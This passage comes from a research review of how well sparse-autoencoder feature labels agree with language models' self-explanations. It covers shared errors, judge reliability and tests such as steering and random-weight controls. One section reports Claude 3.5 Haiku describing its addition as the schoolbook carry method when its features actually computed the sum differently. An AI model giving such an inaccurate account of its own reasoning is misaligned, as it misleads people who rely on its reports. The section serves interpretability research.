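The gap between Serbian and the other languages may be smaller than it looks. Karne chose features that had already fired on the English and Russian versions, which gave those languages an advantage, and he describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. He also recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired only on an earlier word of a Serbian sentence counted as missing it. Neither point obviously favours one Serbian script over the other.

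Nobody appears to have tested self-explanations on these features. Karne says only that natural language autoencoders face the same challenge. A self-explanation would probably omit the problem too. The direction determines what a feature adds to the activation when it fires. Whether it fires on a Serbian sentence depends on the encoder and on how the model processes that sentence, and researchers give the target neither of these when asking for a self-explanation. If feature 20,417 fired on late rent in English but rarely in Serbian, "a bill that someone has failed to pay on time" would not indicate this. The label and the self-explanation could agree and both omit this difference.

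Labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave almost the same ratios of Cyrillic to Latin misses, for example 1.36 at layer 53. Karne takes this as a sign that the failure lies in the features rather than in either labeller. The similar ratios don't show that the two labellers made the same mistakes, because he used the labels only to choose which features to include. Including every feature, whatever its label, did not significantly change the results.

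A smaller check is more informative about the labels themselves. Karne examined 60 cases in which a feature had missed a Serbian sentence. He judged that 92% of the labels at least partly fitted the feature's top passages, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the feature had fired on English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain the concept at all, so the label must have described only part of what activates it. (One person made these judgements and knew which script the feature had missed.)

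Two labellers can share this kind of error. Claude labelled one feature "emergency preparedness" and Gemini labelled it "emergency preparedness and response", but the feature also fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands. That sentence describes an emergency of sorts, but no preparation for one. Both labellers read top passages, so the shared error could come from those passages, from similar priors or from both.

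### Whether people would do better

In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, a person's labels scored about the same as language models' labels. EleutherAI had reported in 2024 that human and model explanations were similar, but its human explanations came from one team member, who covered 35 features, while the models covered 350.

Similar scores don't mean similar mistakes, because a person's label and a model's label could each be right about three-quarters of the test passages but wrong about different ones. A language model also did the scoring, and it may have made better use of labels written in a style like its own. EleutherAI acknowledges that people don't always write explanations with these scores in mind, and that explanations people find good might need to be measured in other ways.

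Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more closely than people's answers do. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so people might have written about rivers almost as often as the models did. If the difference Wenger and Kenett found extends to feature descriptions, several people would be less likely than several models to repeat the same mistake, even if each person made as many mistakes as each model.

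Other errors come from the evidence and would affect any writer. People in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study found patterns in the top sentences even for random directions. An English speaker shown only English passages about presidents and prime ministers would also write "political leaders", without mentioning that the feature often fails to activate on Serbian passages about them. Karne suggests drawing the top passages from several languages, which would probably correct that omission better than replacing the labeller with a person would.

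## What agreement is worth when errors are shared

A label and a self-explanation can be wrong together in several ways, but a match between them may still be good evidence. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how often both are wrong about the same feature, and on how often they then give the same wrong description.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that the label and the self-explanation are each right for 60% of features, and that every feature has 20 equally likely wrong descriptions. If their errors are independent, both are right for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of features and both are wrong for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong description one time in 20, which is 0.8% of all features. They therefore agree on 36.8% of features, and both are right in 98% of those cases.

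Some wrong descriptions are probably more common than others, though. If both models tend to use the same familiar phrases, two wrong descriptions could match 60% of the time, as wrong answers did on the HELM leaderboard, although free-form descriptions may match less often. At the 60% rate, the two descriptions would match and be wrong for 9.6% of features, and only 79% of matches would be right.

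The label and the self-explanation may also tend to fail on the same features. Suppose both are wrong on the same 30% of features instead of 16%. Each is still wrong on 40% in total, so each is wrong alone on 10%, and both are right on 50%. The share of agreements that are right falls to 74%.

| Assumption | Both right | Same mistake | Agreement rate | Agreements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
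| Independent errors, 20 equally likely mistakes | 36% | 0.8% | 36.8% | 98% |
| Wrong texts match 60% of the time | 36% | 9.6% | 45.6% | 79% |
| Texts also fail on the same features | 50% | 18% | 68% | 74% |

The pair of texts in the bottom row has the highest agreement rate, but its agreement is worth the least as evidence. A researcher who measured only the agreement rate would prefer that pair.

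For the general case, let $a$ be the probability that the label is right and $b$ the probability that the self-explanation is right. Let $w$ be the probability that both are wrong, and $c$ the probability that two wrong texts match. Both texts are right with probability $a+b-1+w$, so

$$P(\text{both right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{a+b-1+w}{a+b-1+w+cw}.$$

It is easier to compare the effects of $w$ and $c$ if we write the odds that an agreement is right:

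$$\frac{a+b-1+w}{cw} = \frac{1}{c}\left(1+\frac{a+b-1}{w}\right).$$

With $a=b=0.6$, the bracket is 2.25 when the texts fail independently and 1.5 when they always fail together. Raising $c$ from 0.05 to 0.6 divides the odds by 12. In this example, drawing on the same wrong descriptions lowers the odds far more than tending to fail on the same features. If the texts always fail together and always make the same mistake, the odds are 1.5 to 1, which is the 60% we started with, so agreement adds nothing.

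The formula assumes that every description is either right or wrong, that two right descriptions always match, and that the judge never makes a mistake. None of these assumptions quite holds. For example, "overdue payments" is partly right about a feature for lateness, and the label and self-explanation for the "compile" feature differed although neither was wrong.

The formula also averages over features, which can hide large differences between them. Suppose each text is right on 90% of the easy features and 30% of the hard ones, and half of the features are easy. The average is still 60%. Even if the texts err independently within each half, both are wrong on 25% of all features, almost all of them hard. With $c$ at 0.6, 75% of all agreements are right, but this figure combines 99% on the easy features with 23% on the hard ones, where most agreements are therefore shared mistakes.

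### Separating the method from the content

An agreement rate alone can't show how much of a match comes from the feature and how much from the way language models write. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod table addresses this problem by measuring several traits with several methods and listing the correlation between every pair of scores. As Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) summarise the idea in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, scores for the same trait should correlate strongly whatever the method, and more strongly than scores for different traits. The table also shows whether scores for different traits correlate more than expected when they share a method, which would suggest that the method itself affects the scores.

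For feature descriptions, the features take the place of the traits, and the labeller and the self-explaining target are the methods. A judge could rate the similarity of each pair of texts from 0 to 100 in place of a correlation. With invented ratings, a small version of the table might look like this:

| Texts compared | Same feature | Different features |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 85 | 45 |
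| Two self-explanations | 80 | 40 |
| A label and a self-explanation | 60 | 35 |

Studies of agreement usually report the 60, which is the score for a label and a self-explanation of the same feature. But a label and a self-explanation of two different features score 35, so at most 25 points reflect anything about the particular feature. Two labels for different features score 45, and the extra 10 points come from the labeller's style. If a label and a self-explanation of the same feature also scored only 45, they would be no more alike than two labels for different features, and Campbell and Fiske would not count that as validation. The 85 and the 80 come from running each method twice on the same feature, so they measure reliability.

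Comparing randomly chosen features removes the phrases that appear everywhere, but not the mistakes specific to one feature. The phrase "overdue payments" for feature 20,417 would still count towards the 25 points. To catch this, a researcher would have to compare similar features too. Suppose that feature 8,155 does track overdue payments. If the label for feature 20,417 matches the self-explanation of feature 8,155 as well as it matches the self-explanation of feature 20,417, the descriptions don't distinguish the two features.

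Nobody appears to have built such a table for labels and self-explanations, but Desai and colleagues have applied the approach to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Some benchmarks with similar designs, such as the same answer format, ranked the models more alike than benchmarks for the same concept did. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, gave a ranking closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks. So in measurements of language models, a shared method can make results agree more than shared content does, although this study compared test scores, not descriptions.

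Desai and colleagues also had no benchmark that had been shown to be valid and could serve as the standard for the others, so they compared each benchmark with its whole group. A similar study of features could collect four or five descriptions of each feature, by methods as different as possible, and look for any that differ from the rest. Desai and colleagues add that a weak correlation between two reasoning benchmarks may only mean that they define reasoning in different but valid ways, much as the two descriptions of the "compile" feature differed.

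### The judge's own errors

A judge can match two vague phrases that describe different things, and it can miss a match between two texts with different wording. Let $A$ be the true agreement rate, $s$ the probability that the judge accepts a true match and $f$ the probability that it accepts a false one. The reported rate is then

$$m = sA + f(1-A).$$

Suppose 40% of pairs truly match, and the judge accepts 80% of the true matches and 20% of the other pairs. It then reports agreement for 44% of all pairs, which is close to the true rate of 40%. But more than a quarter of those reported agreements (12 of the 44 percentage points) are false matches.

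Researchers can estimate $f$ with a shuffled-label baseline. They pair each self-explanation with the label of a different feature, chosen at random, and put the same question to the judge. If it accepts 20% of the shuffled pairs, an agreement rate of 44% is much less impressive than it would be if the judge accepted 1%. With an estimate of $s$ as well, which requires people to identify some true matches, the true rate is

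$$A = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

The baseline matters because many features have similar descriptions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed labels that people had written for 722 features in two small models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in 18 layers, so about 2% of random pairs would share that label. Five labels for types of plural noun covered 193 features, and a judge that treated them as equivalent would match about 7% of random pairs on these labels alone. Many of the features in this collection come from the same area of grammar, so a random sample might overlap less.

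When a label and a self-explanation both read "plural nouns", both can be true, but their agreement can't show what sets this feature apart from the other 100. McCann calculates that the average label in this collection could refer to about seven features.

Meng and colleagues trained a separate version of their system for each strength at which they inserted the features' directions. At the usual strength, the descriptions matched the labels for 80.5% of the early features and 56.1% of the features in the strictly filtered sample from the whole SAE. At a twentieth of that strength, the figures were still 44.5% and 16.2%. The weaker version may have learned to read a faint signal, or it may have learned phrases that match many labels. Giving the judge shuffled labels would help to show which.

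The judge's instructions can also make it score generously. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score descriptions on a five-point scale and told it to choose 5 when unsure between a 4 and a 5. One of their worked examples gives "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" a 4 when the expected description is "references to music". By that standard, "overdue payments" would score well as a description of a feature for lateness, even though the judge should catch that it is too narrow.

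To test this judge, Li and colleagues had a person compare 100 pairs of descriptions and choose the one in each pair that came closer to its label. The person and the judge made the same choice for 64 pairs and opposite choices for only 3. The researchers report 81.25% agreement, which includes partial credit for near misses. This supports using the judge to rank descriptions, but a judge that scored every description too generously could rank them just as well. When the researchers checked the lowest-scoring descriptions by hand, they attributed 11% of the low scores to the judge, which had rejected descriptions over slight differences in wording. That check left out the high-scoring descriptions, where any false matches would be.

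*TheoremGraph* (2026) reports a check of accepted matches on a different task, linking theorems in mathematics papers to versions written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether pairs stated the same result, and a mathematician graded ten of its matches. Five were rated too generously. For instance, one was labeled exact when the paper proved only a special case. The ten were difficult cases from pairs that already looked very similar, so 50% is not a general error rate.

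The judge made these errors because it worked from a one-line summary of each theorem, which left out the conditions that distinguish a true match from a near one. Similarly, a judge that compares feature descriptions usually receives two short phrases and no passages, so it can't tell whether the feature also fires on late trains.

Adding more judges may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised judge made 92 errors when it graded answers to health questions. Three language models judged the same cases and repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, while 27.5% would be expected if their errors were independent. On the 12 errors where the first judge was most confident, the three models gave the same wrong verdict 32 times out of 36, so a majority vote would have confirmed nearly all of those errors.

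### The comparison on Gemma 2B

Kharlapenko and colleagues made the most direct comparison between labels and untrained self-explanations. They took half the features from an SAE at layer 6 of Gemma 2B and inserted each feature's direction at scales from 0 to 200, which gave 32 explanations per feature. They then removed cases with low self-similarity, where the model seemed not to have picked up the direction, and used Llama 70B to judge whether the remaining explanations agreed with GPT-3.5's labels on Neuronpedia.

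The agreement rate was about 51% with all 32 explanations and about 54% with the best three, as ranked by self-similarity and entropy together. The smaller set's higher score is odd, because the full set includes the best three and should have done at least as well if one match among the 32 had been enough. Perhaps the judge was more likely to miss a correct explanation in a long list of poor ones.

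The filter probably affected these rates too, and the researchers acknowledge that it makes mistakes in both directions. In another layer, one feature had low self-similarity even though the model captured some of its meaning. A feature for "Sara" and "trace" had high self-similarity even though the model failed to explain it. The filter should still have removed more hard features than easy ones, so the agreement rate for all features would probably be lower.

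Kharlapenko and colleagues then randomly selected 100 features on which the judge had found a disagreement, and assessed both texts by hand twice, once by a lenient standard and once by a strict one. To meet the lenient standard, a self-explanation had to convey the meaning of the concept, as with "compile". The strict standard required more than that.

| Verdict on 100 disagreements | Lenient | Strict |
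|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the label is right | 9 | 21 |
| Both are right | 30 | 29 |
| Both are right, but the correct self-explanation is not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Self-explanation won by 33 to 9 on the lenient standard, and the two methods were level on the strict one. Neither result shows how self-explanation would compare with a modern labeller.

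The table also shows that both texts were right for 35 of the 100 features on the lenient standard and 39 on the strict one, so the judge was wrong about more than a third of the disagreements it reported. If these 100 features were typical, Llama 70B missed a true match on 17% to 19% of all the features tested, and the two texts actually agreed on about 70%. But checking disagreements can only raise the agreement rate, and checking the agreements too might have lowered it by finding vague phrases that the judge should not have matched.

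We can also roughly estimate whether the two methods failed on the same features. We assume that every reported agreement was right, which is the most favourable case, and leave out the features that were hard to interpret. On the lenient standard, the label was then wrong for about 24% of the features and the self-explanation for about 12%. If the failures were independent, both would be wrong on about 3% of features, but the hand check implies nearly 8%. The strict standard gives almost the same result. This estimate is based on only 15 features, and false matches by the judge could change it, but it suggests that some features are hard for both methods.

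In all 15 of these cases, the judge had found that the two wrong texts differed. Any shared mistakes would be among the unchecked agreements, and their number depends on how often two wrong texts match. Fewer than 1% of the agreements are shared mistakes if wrong texts match 5% of the time, but about 22% are if they match 60% of the time. The published numbers are consistent with both match rates, and checking 100 agreements by hand would have been enough to distinguish between them.

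The researchers claim that the two methods make different errors, but this is untested for the features where a reader would be most inclined to trust both the label and the self-explanation.

### Newer comparisons

Later studies have compared untrained self-explanations with Neuronpedia labels on other models, and their results vary enormously.

| Target model | Explanations tried per feature | Agreement with the label |
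|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 32 | 51% of features |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, best one kept | average similarity of 40.1 out of 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5, best one kept | average similarity of 24.1 out of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 1.2% to 2.5% of features |

The first row is from Kharlapenko and colleagues, the middle two are from Li and colleagues, and the last is from Meng and colleagues. The similarity scores are not percentages of features, so they can't be compared directly with the other figures. Even so, a model with 27 billion parameters is unlikely to be so much worse at explaining its own features than one with 2 billion. The studies differed in how many scales they tried, where they inserted the direction, which features they kept and how they instructed the judge. An agreement rate from one study is therefore a poor benchmark for another.

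For Gemma-2-9B, a label borrowed from the most similar feature in the training data scored 32.4, resembling the correct label more closely than the model's own explanation did. The same was true of Llama. A borrowed label is a stricter baseline than a shuffled one because it comes from a feature that probably has something in common with the feature under test. A self-explanation that doesn't score higher than a borrowed label could still be accurate, but its resemblance to the correct label is weak evidence that it is.

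Pepper and colleagues compared the labels and the self-explanations with the behaviour of features from Llama-3.1-8B, rather than with each other. In one test, a language model used a label or self-explanation to predict which passages activate the feature. The labels scored 0.722 and the untrained self-explanations 0.577, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In another test, a language model wrote new passages to fit the description. The feature fired on 36.6% of the passages written from labels and 30.1% of those written from self-explanations.

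These results suggest that the labels were the better descriptions, at least of where a feature fires. They also nearly supply the quantity missing from the formula. For 34.5% of features, none of the passages written from the label activated the feature. For passages written from the self-explanations, the figure was 51.2%. If the two methods failed independently, both would fail on about 18% of features. If the self-explanations failed wherever the labels did, both would fail on 34.5%. The totals can't show where the actual rate falls between these two figures, but a feature-by-feature comparison of the same data would. Some of the joint failures would come from features that hardly ever fire, which are difficult to activate from any description.

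### When the two texts disagree

When the two texts disagree, a researcher at least knows which features to check. In the bottom row of the first table, the texts disagree on 32% of features, and exactly one of them is right in nearly two-thirds of those cases.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two features for which the Neuronpedia label disagreed with the description from a model trained to explain features, and further testing helped to settle both disagreements. The first label described instructions for web development, while the model's description was of the programming language Dart and objects used in its programs. Passages written from the label didn't activate the feature at all. The second label was "third-person singular verbs", while the model's description was of the word "Hates" in film titles. Passages written from this label also failed to activate the feature, while two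 written from the model's description activated it more strongly than any passage on Neuronpedia. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their system's strengths, so the cases don't show how often the label is the one that's wrong.

Two language models could easily share the mistaken label "third-person singular verbs", because "hates" is such a verb and a grammatical category is a more familiar description than a single word in film titles. If the trained model had made the same generalisation, a judge would have reported a match and nobody would have had a reason to write the test passages.

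Anthropic's researchers found another kind of disagreement in 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. When they asked the model how it had worked out 36 + 59, it said it had used the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the one, then adding the tens. But some of its features estimated the size of the sum while others worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two results.

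Most writing about addition describes the schoolbook method, so the model could have given this answer without any knowledge of its own calculation. A labeller given only a list of correct sums might also have mentioned carrying, and the two descriptions would have agreed. The researchers could see that the model's calculation differed from the schoolbook method because they had mapped which pairs of numbers activated each feature. The features for the last digit responded to the final digits of the two numbers, whatever the tens were.

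## Tests that separate common wording from what a feature computes

Labels and self-explanations need to be checked against the target model's own behaviour, as in the check that showed Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of addition was wrong. For example, researchers can measure whether a feature fires on a new sentence, or see what the model writes when they strengthen the feature. Each test detects only some of the shared errors.

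### Predicting where a feature fires

Any description of a feature implies predictions about new text. Huang and colleagues set a strict standard for these in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, their 2023 study of OpenAI's labels. They took a label to mean that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept, and only on those. A label can then fail in two ways, which two standard measures capture:

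$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct predictions of firing}}{\text{all predictions of firing}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct predictions of firing}}{\text{all passages that fire}}.$$

Suppose researchers test the label "overdue payments" on 200 passages. Feature 20,417 fires on 100 of them: 50 about unpaid money and 50 about other kinds of lateness. The label predicts firing only on the 50 about money, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. If the researchers had only written new sentences from the label and checked whether those sentences activated the feature, they would have found nothing wrong. The self-explanation about an unpaid bill would have passed the same check.

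Two recent systems run such tests with agents, which are language models that work in steps and use the results of earlier ones. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, GPT-5 writes a test sentence, the target model processes it, and GPT-5 receives the feature's activation strength. It then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another sentence.

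The researchers compared SAGE's explanations with labels that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass using Neuronpedia's method, for 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from an explanation that activate the feature to at least half of its highest known strength. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for the single-pass labels. Predictive accuracy is a simulator's score on new passages with high, medium and low activation. It differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for the single-pass labels, and was the same for both in one layer.

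Many of the published corrections replace a familiar category with something narrower. One single-pass label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the feature activated on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". Another label mentioned land-based habitats, animals and planets, but the feature responded mainly to the word "terrestrial". A target model could easily make the same generalisations when describing these features, and a judge would then count its description as matching the label. Testing the features on near misses such as "won't" would expose the shared error.

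The test can also expose a shared factual mistake, because GPT-5 performs every role in SAGE but doesn't determine the activations. If GPT-5 misdefined demurrage as a customs duty, it would write sentences about customs duties, and feature 20,417 would not fire on them.

GPT-5 still chooses the test sentences, though, which makes labels that are too narrow harder to catch. If a feature responds to lateness in general but is labeled "overdue payments", every sentence about an unpaid bill would confirm the label, and GPT-5 would have no particular reason to try a sentence about a late train. SAGE's instructions require at least one hypothesis about what should not activate the feature, which helps catch labels that are too broad. Testing passages that the label excludes would help catch narrow ones. The held-out passages with weak activations partly do this, since researchers select them by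 how strongly the feature activates rather than by a description.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar loop. For each hypothesis, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not. The agent scores the hypothesis on seven measures, averages its ranks across them, and revises it up to four times. The researchers then check whether the original one-pass label or a revision ranks first.

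| Model that writes and revises | Features | Original label ranks first | A revision ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently outperforms the original labels. But each original is ranked against four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The rate is close to 80% for Gemini and Claude, and GPT-4o mini's original labels rank first more than 20% of the time. These win rates therefore don't show that a typical revision is better than the original. Comparing the original directly with the final revision would be more informative.

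Some revisions look like real improvements. One original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and all four revisions added that the text was informal French. However, one of the seven measures is a language model's rating of how well the hypothesis fits the top passages, so a label like "overdue payments" could rank highly.

### Changing the feature and reading the output

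Tests of firing can't show what a feature does to the model's next words. For that, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations while it writes:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,\frac{\mathbf{w}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert}.$$

A positive $c$ strengthens the feature and a negative $c$ suppresses it. The researchers compare the resulting text with what the description predicts. This could expose an effect that both the label and the self-explanation miss, such as the apologies that feature 20,417 promotes. It would not reveal that the label leaves out some of the texts on which the feature fires.

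Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers usually try too few values of $c$. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B with the working label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements like "as an AI, I don't have feelings". They asked the model eight questions about its identity and collected 96 answers at each of five settings.

| Value of $c$ | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
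|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers with varied, unrepetitive wording | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature reduced disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature promoted them. At +500 the model instead wrote in a contemplative voice about pondering "the nature of thought". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label names an activation regime and not a causal axis, meaning that it describes the texts in which the feature usually fires but not the effects of turning the feature up or down across its whole range.

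Two problems weaken the case. Most answers at +500 had begun to recycle phrases, as the table shows, so some of the missing disclaimers may reflect general damage. The working label may also have been poor. When Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the same feature from four of its top passages, it wrote "introspective self-reflection on personal thoughts, growth, and purpose". From that label, we would expect roughly a contemplative voice. The researchers reply that the new label still omits the fact that the strengthened feature imposes this voice on any topic, including recipes.

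Their cleaner example is from Gemma 2 2B, where suppressing a feature with a similar label reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%. All 36 answers at that setting used a collective "we", compared with 5.6% normally, and the text was almost as varied as before. The drop in disclaimers is expected from the label, but the use of "we" is not. The researchers also screened 50 features in Qwen, using 12,000 generated texts, and found no other convincing case. They do not estimate how common the problem is.

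In a second experiment, suppressing three Qwen features together had an effect that no description of a single feature would include. The features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing one at a time at $c = -500$ left recipes and car instructions intact, but suppressing all three sometimes replaced ingredients or quantities in recipes with invented codes. An automatic count found such codes in 7 of 72 texts, but in none of 360 texts for five other sets of three features. In Llama, however, suppressing one feature strongly enough to match the size of the combined change did comparable damage, so the size of the change may explain part of the effect.

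*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) uses evidence from the model's output earlier, when the labeller writes the description. One method lists the tokens that a feature's direction promotes, and another strengthens the feature and records which tokens become more probable. Descriptions based on these tokens captured the feature's effects better than descriptions based on passages, and combining the two kinds of evidence worked best overall. Using output evidence should reduce shared blind spots about effects. But a language model still turns the tokens into a phrase, so its verbal prior can still lead it to choose "overdue payments" from a list that also contains "belated" and "delayed".

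Steering tests are also less independent of the self-explanation than of the label, because inserting a direction to obtain a self-explanation is itself a form of steering. Firing tests are biased toward the label, since it comes from passages on which the feature fires. A study that uses only one of these tests may therefore find one text better only because it came from evidence similar to the test's.

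### Measures that need no description

An intruder test measures whether a feature has any recognisable pattern. A reader sees, for example, four passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The reader never writes or sees a description, so stock phrases can't raise the score.

The test is most useful for features that have no clear pattern. If readers can't find the intruder but the label and self-explanation still match, the match probably comes from shared habits of description. The test would not reveal the mistake about feature 20,417, because a passage about gardening would stand out from four about unpaid bills. A more informative set would contain a late train, an overdue baby, an unpaid bill and a late apology, with a bill paid on time as the intruder. A reader who thought only of overdue payments would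 struggle with that set.

It is also possible to dispense with passages. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work from the weights of the target model and the SAE. They calculate two lists of scores for each feature, with one score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{s}_i^{\text{in}} = W_E\,\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{s}_i^{\text{out}} = W_U\,N(\mathbf{w}_i).$$

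Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the row of the encoder matrix that determines when feature $i$ fires, and $W_E$ holds the model's starting vector for each token. Tokens with high scores in $\mathbf{s}_i^{\text{in}}$ tend to switch the feature on. The matrix $W_U$ scores possible next tokens and $N$ is the model's final normalisation, so the feature promotes tokens with high scores in $\mathbf{s}_i^{\text{out}}$.

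Liu and Deng count a feature as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores concentrate on a few tokens. With $\mathbf{s}_i^{\text{out}}$, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B pass all three criteria. These shares depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median values in one layer of each model. A language model that judged the features without knowing how they had scored agreed closely with the classification, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

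They also tested whether the feature affected the highest-scoring token. They switched off 100 semantic features per layer and measured the change in the model's score for that token. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic feature of similar size that fired at the same place. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

For a feature like "can't", a list of tokens could immediately show that a label about all negative contractions is too broad. A list would be less informative for most features, since about three-quarters of Gemma's features don't have a coherent one by this standard. Some of those features may have effects that are hard to describe. Liu and Deng identified features that strongly influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Removing one of these typically changed the attention pattern at least nine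 times as much as removing a matched feature. A label and a self-explanation could agree about such a feature's topic and both omit its effect on attention.

In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features have a coherent list of tokens that activate them, but few have a coherent list of tokens they promote. In late layers, the pattern reverses. A researcher who used the weights to check only promoted tokens could therefore wrongly conclude that an early feature has no clear meaning, when it detects a particular word for later layers to use.

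### Controls with little or nothing to find

These tests all need a baseline, because a description can score above zero without being about the feature. Shuffling the labels provides a baseline for the judge, but it can't show whether the label or the self-explanation is correct.

Researchers can use random directions to test whether the labeller and the target model share writing habits. They collect the passages that lie furthest along a random direction, give them to the labeller, and ask the target model to explain the same direction. The labeller may well find a pattern, as people did for random directions in BERT. If the two descriptions match more often than descriptions paired at random, similar writing habits may be the reason, although the direction could also carry some real information that both models pick up.

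In steering tests, a random direction used as a control has to change the activations by as much as the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested 50 such directions in Qwen. Only 6 of the 2,400 resulting texts contained apparent placeholder codes, compared with 7 of 72 for the three suppressed features. But the random directions also reduced the variety of the wording by about a third. Without this control, a researcher might attribute that loss of variety to the feature.

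One control replaces the target model with a model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of such models and ran the usual labelling process. The labels scored about as well as labels for SAEs from trained language models.

This result is compatible with Paulo and colleagues' finding that labels for an SAE with random weights scored barely above chance, because the two studies randomized different parts. Paulo and colleagues used an untrained SAE on a trained language model, while Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on a language model with random weights. A language model with random weights still produces different activations for different words, so an SAE trained on those activations can find a feature that fires on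 "Tuesday", and a labeller can describe it correctly.

The high scores therefore show that a good score is no evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned, though the labels may still be true. The same control would be useful for self-explanations, but it would have to be modified because a model with random weights can't write an answer. Researchers would have to pass its features to a trained verbalizer through a learned map between the two models' activations. If the verbalizer's descriptions matched the labels mostly on features for single words, that would show that such matches can occur without any learned computation in the model being described.

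### How much the scores vary

A test can only decide between two descriptions if it gives similar results when repeated. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026, presented at ICML), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how similar those results are. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment from SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the scoring process at a time: the body of text, the random draw of activating passages, the labeller, or the wording of the label.

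Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance in scores between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the process changes. A value near 1 means that the score mostly reflects the feature. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores have nothing in common.)

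| What changed | Simulator score | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Labeller | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus. When different passages were drawn from the same text, a feature's new scores were almost unrelated to its earlier ones. On every measure except fuzzing, the top ten features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Average scores were much more stable. For example, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text.

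Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design did, on every measure and in both models. For the simulator score on Pythia, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%. A low ICC can occur without faulty measurement, because a feature may really respond differently to Wikipedia and to computer code. That explanation is less convincing for two collections of general web text, but scores disagreed between those too. The study used one scoring model throughout and one layer of each target, so the figures may differ for other scoring models, layers or targets.

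Fuzzing is a particular concern because its scores changed even when the researchers only reworded the label. If a label is "overdue payments" and a self-explanation is "bills not paid on time", a difference between their fuzzing scores might come entirely from the wording. The researchers also found that labels stayed similar in meaning across conditions while their scores varied widely. Similarity between two descriptions therefore can't replace testing them, and a single test on one sample of passages can't show which description of a particular feature is better.

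### Changing who writes the description

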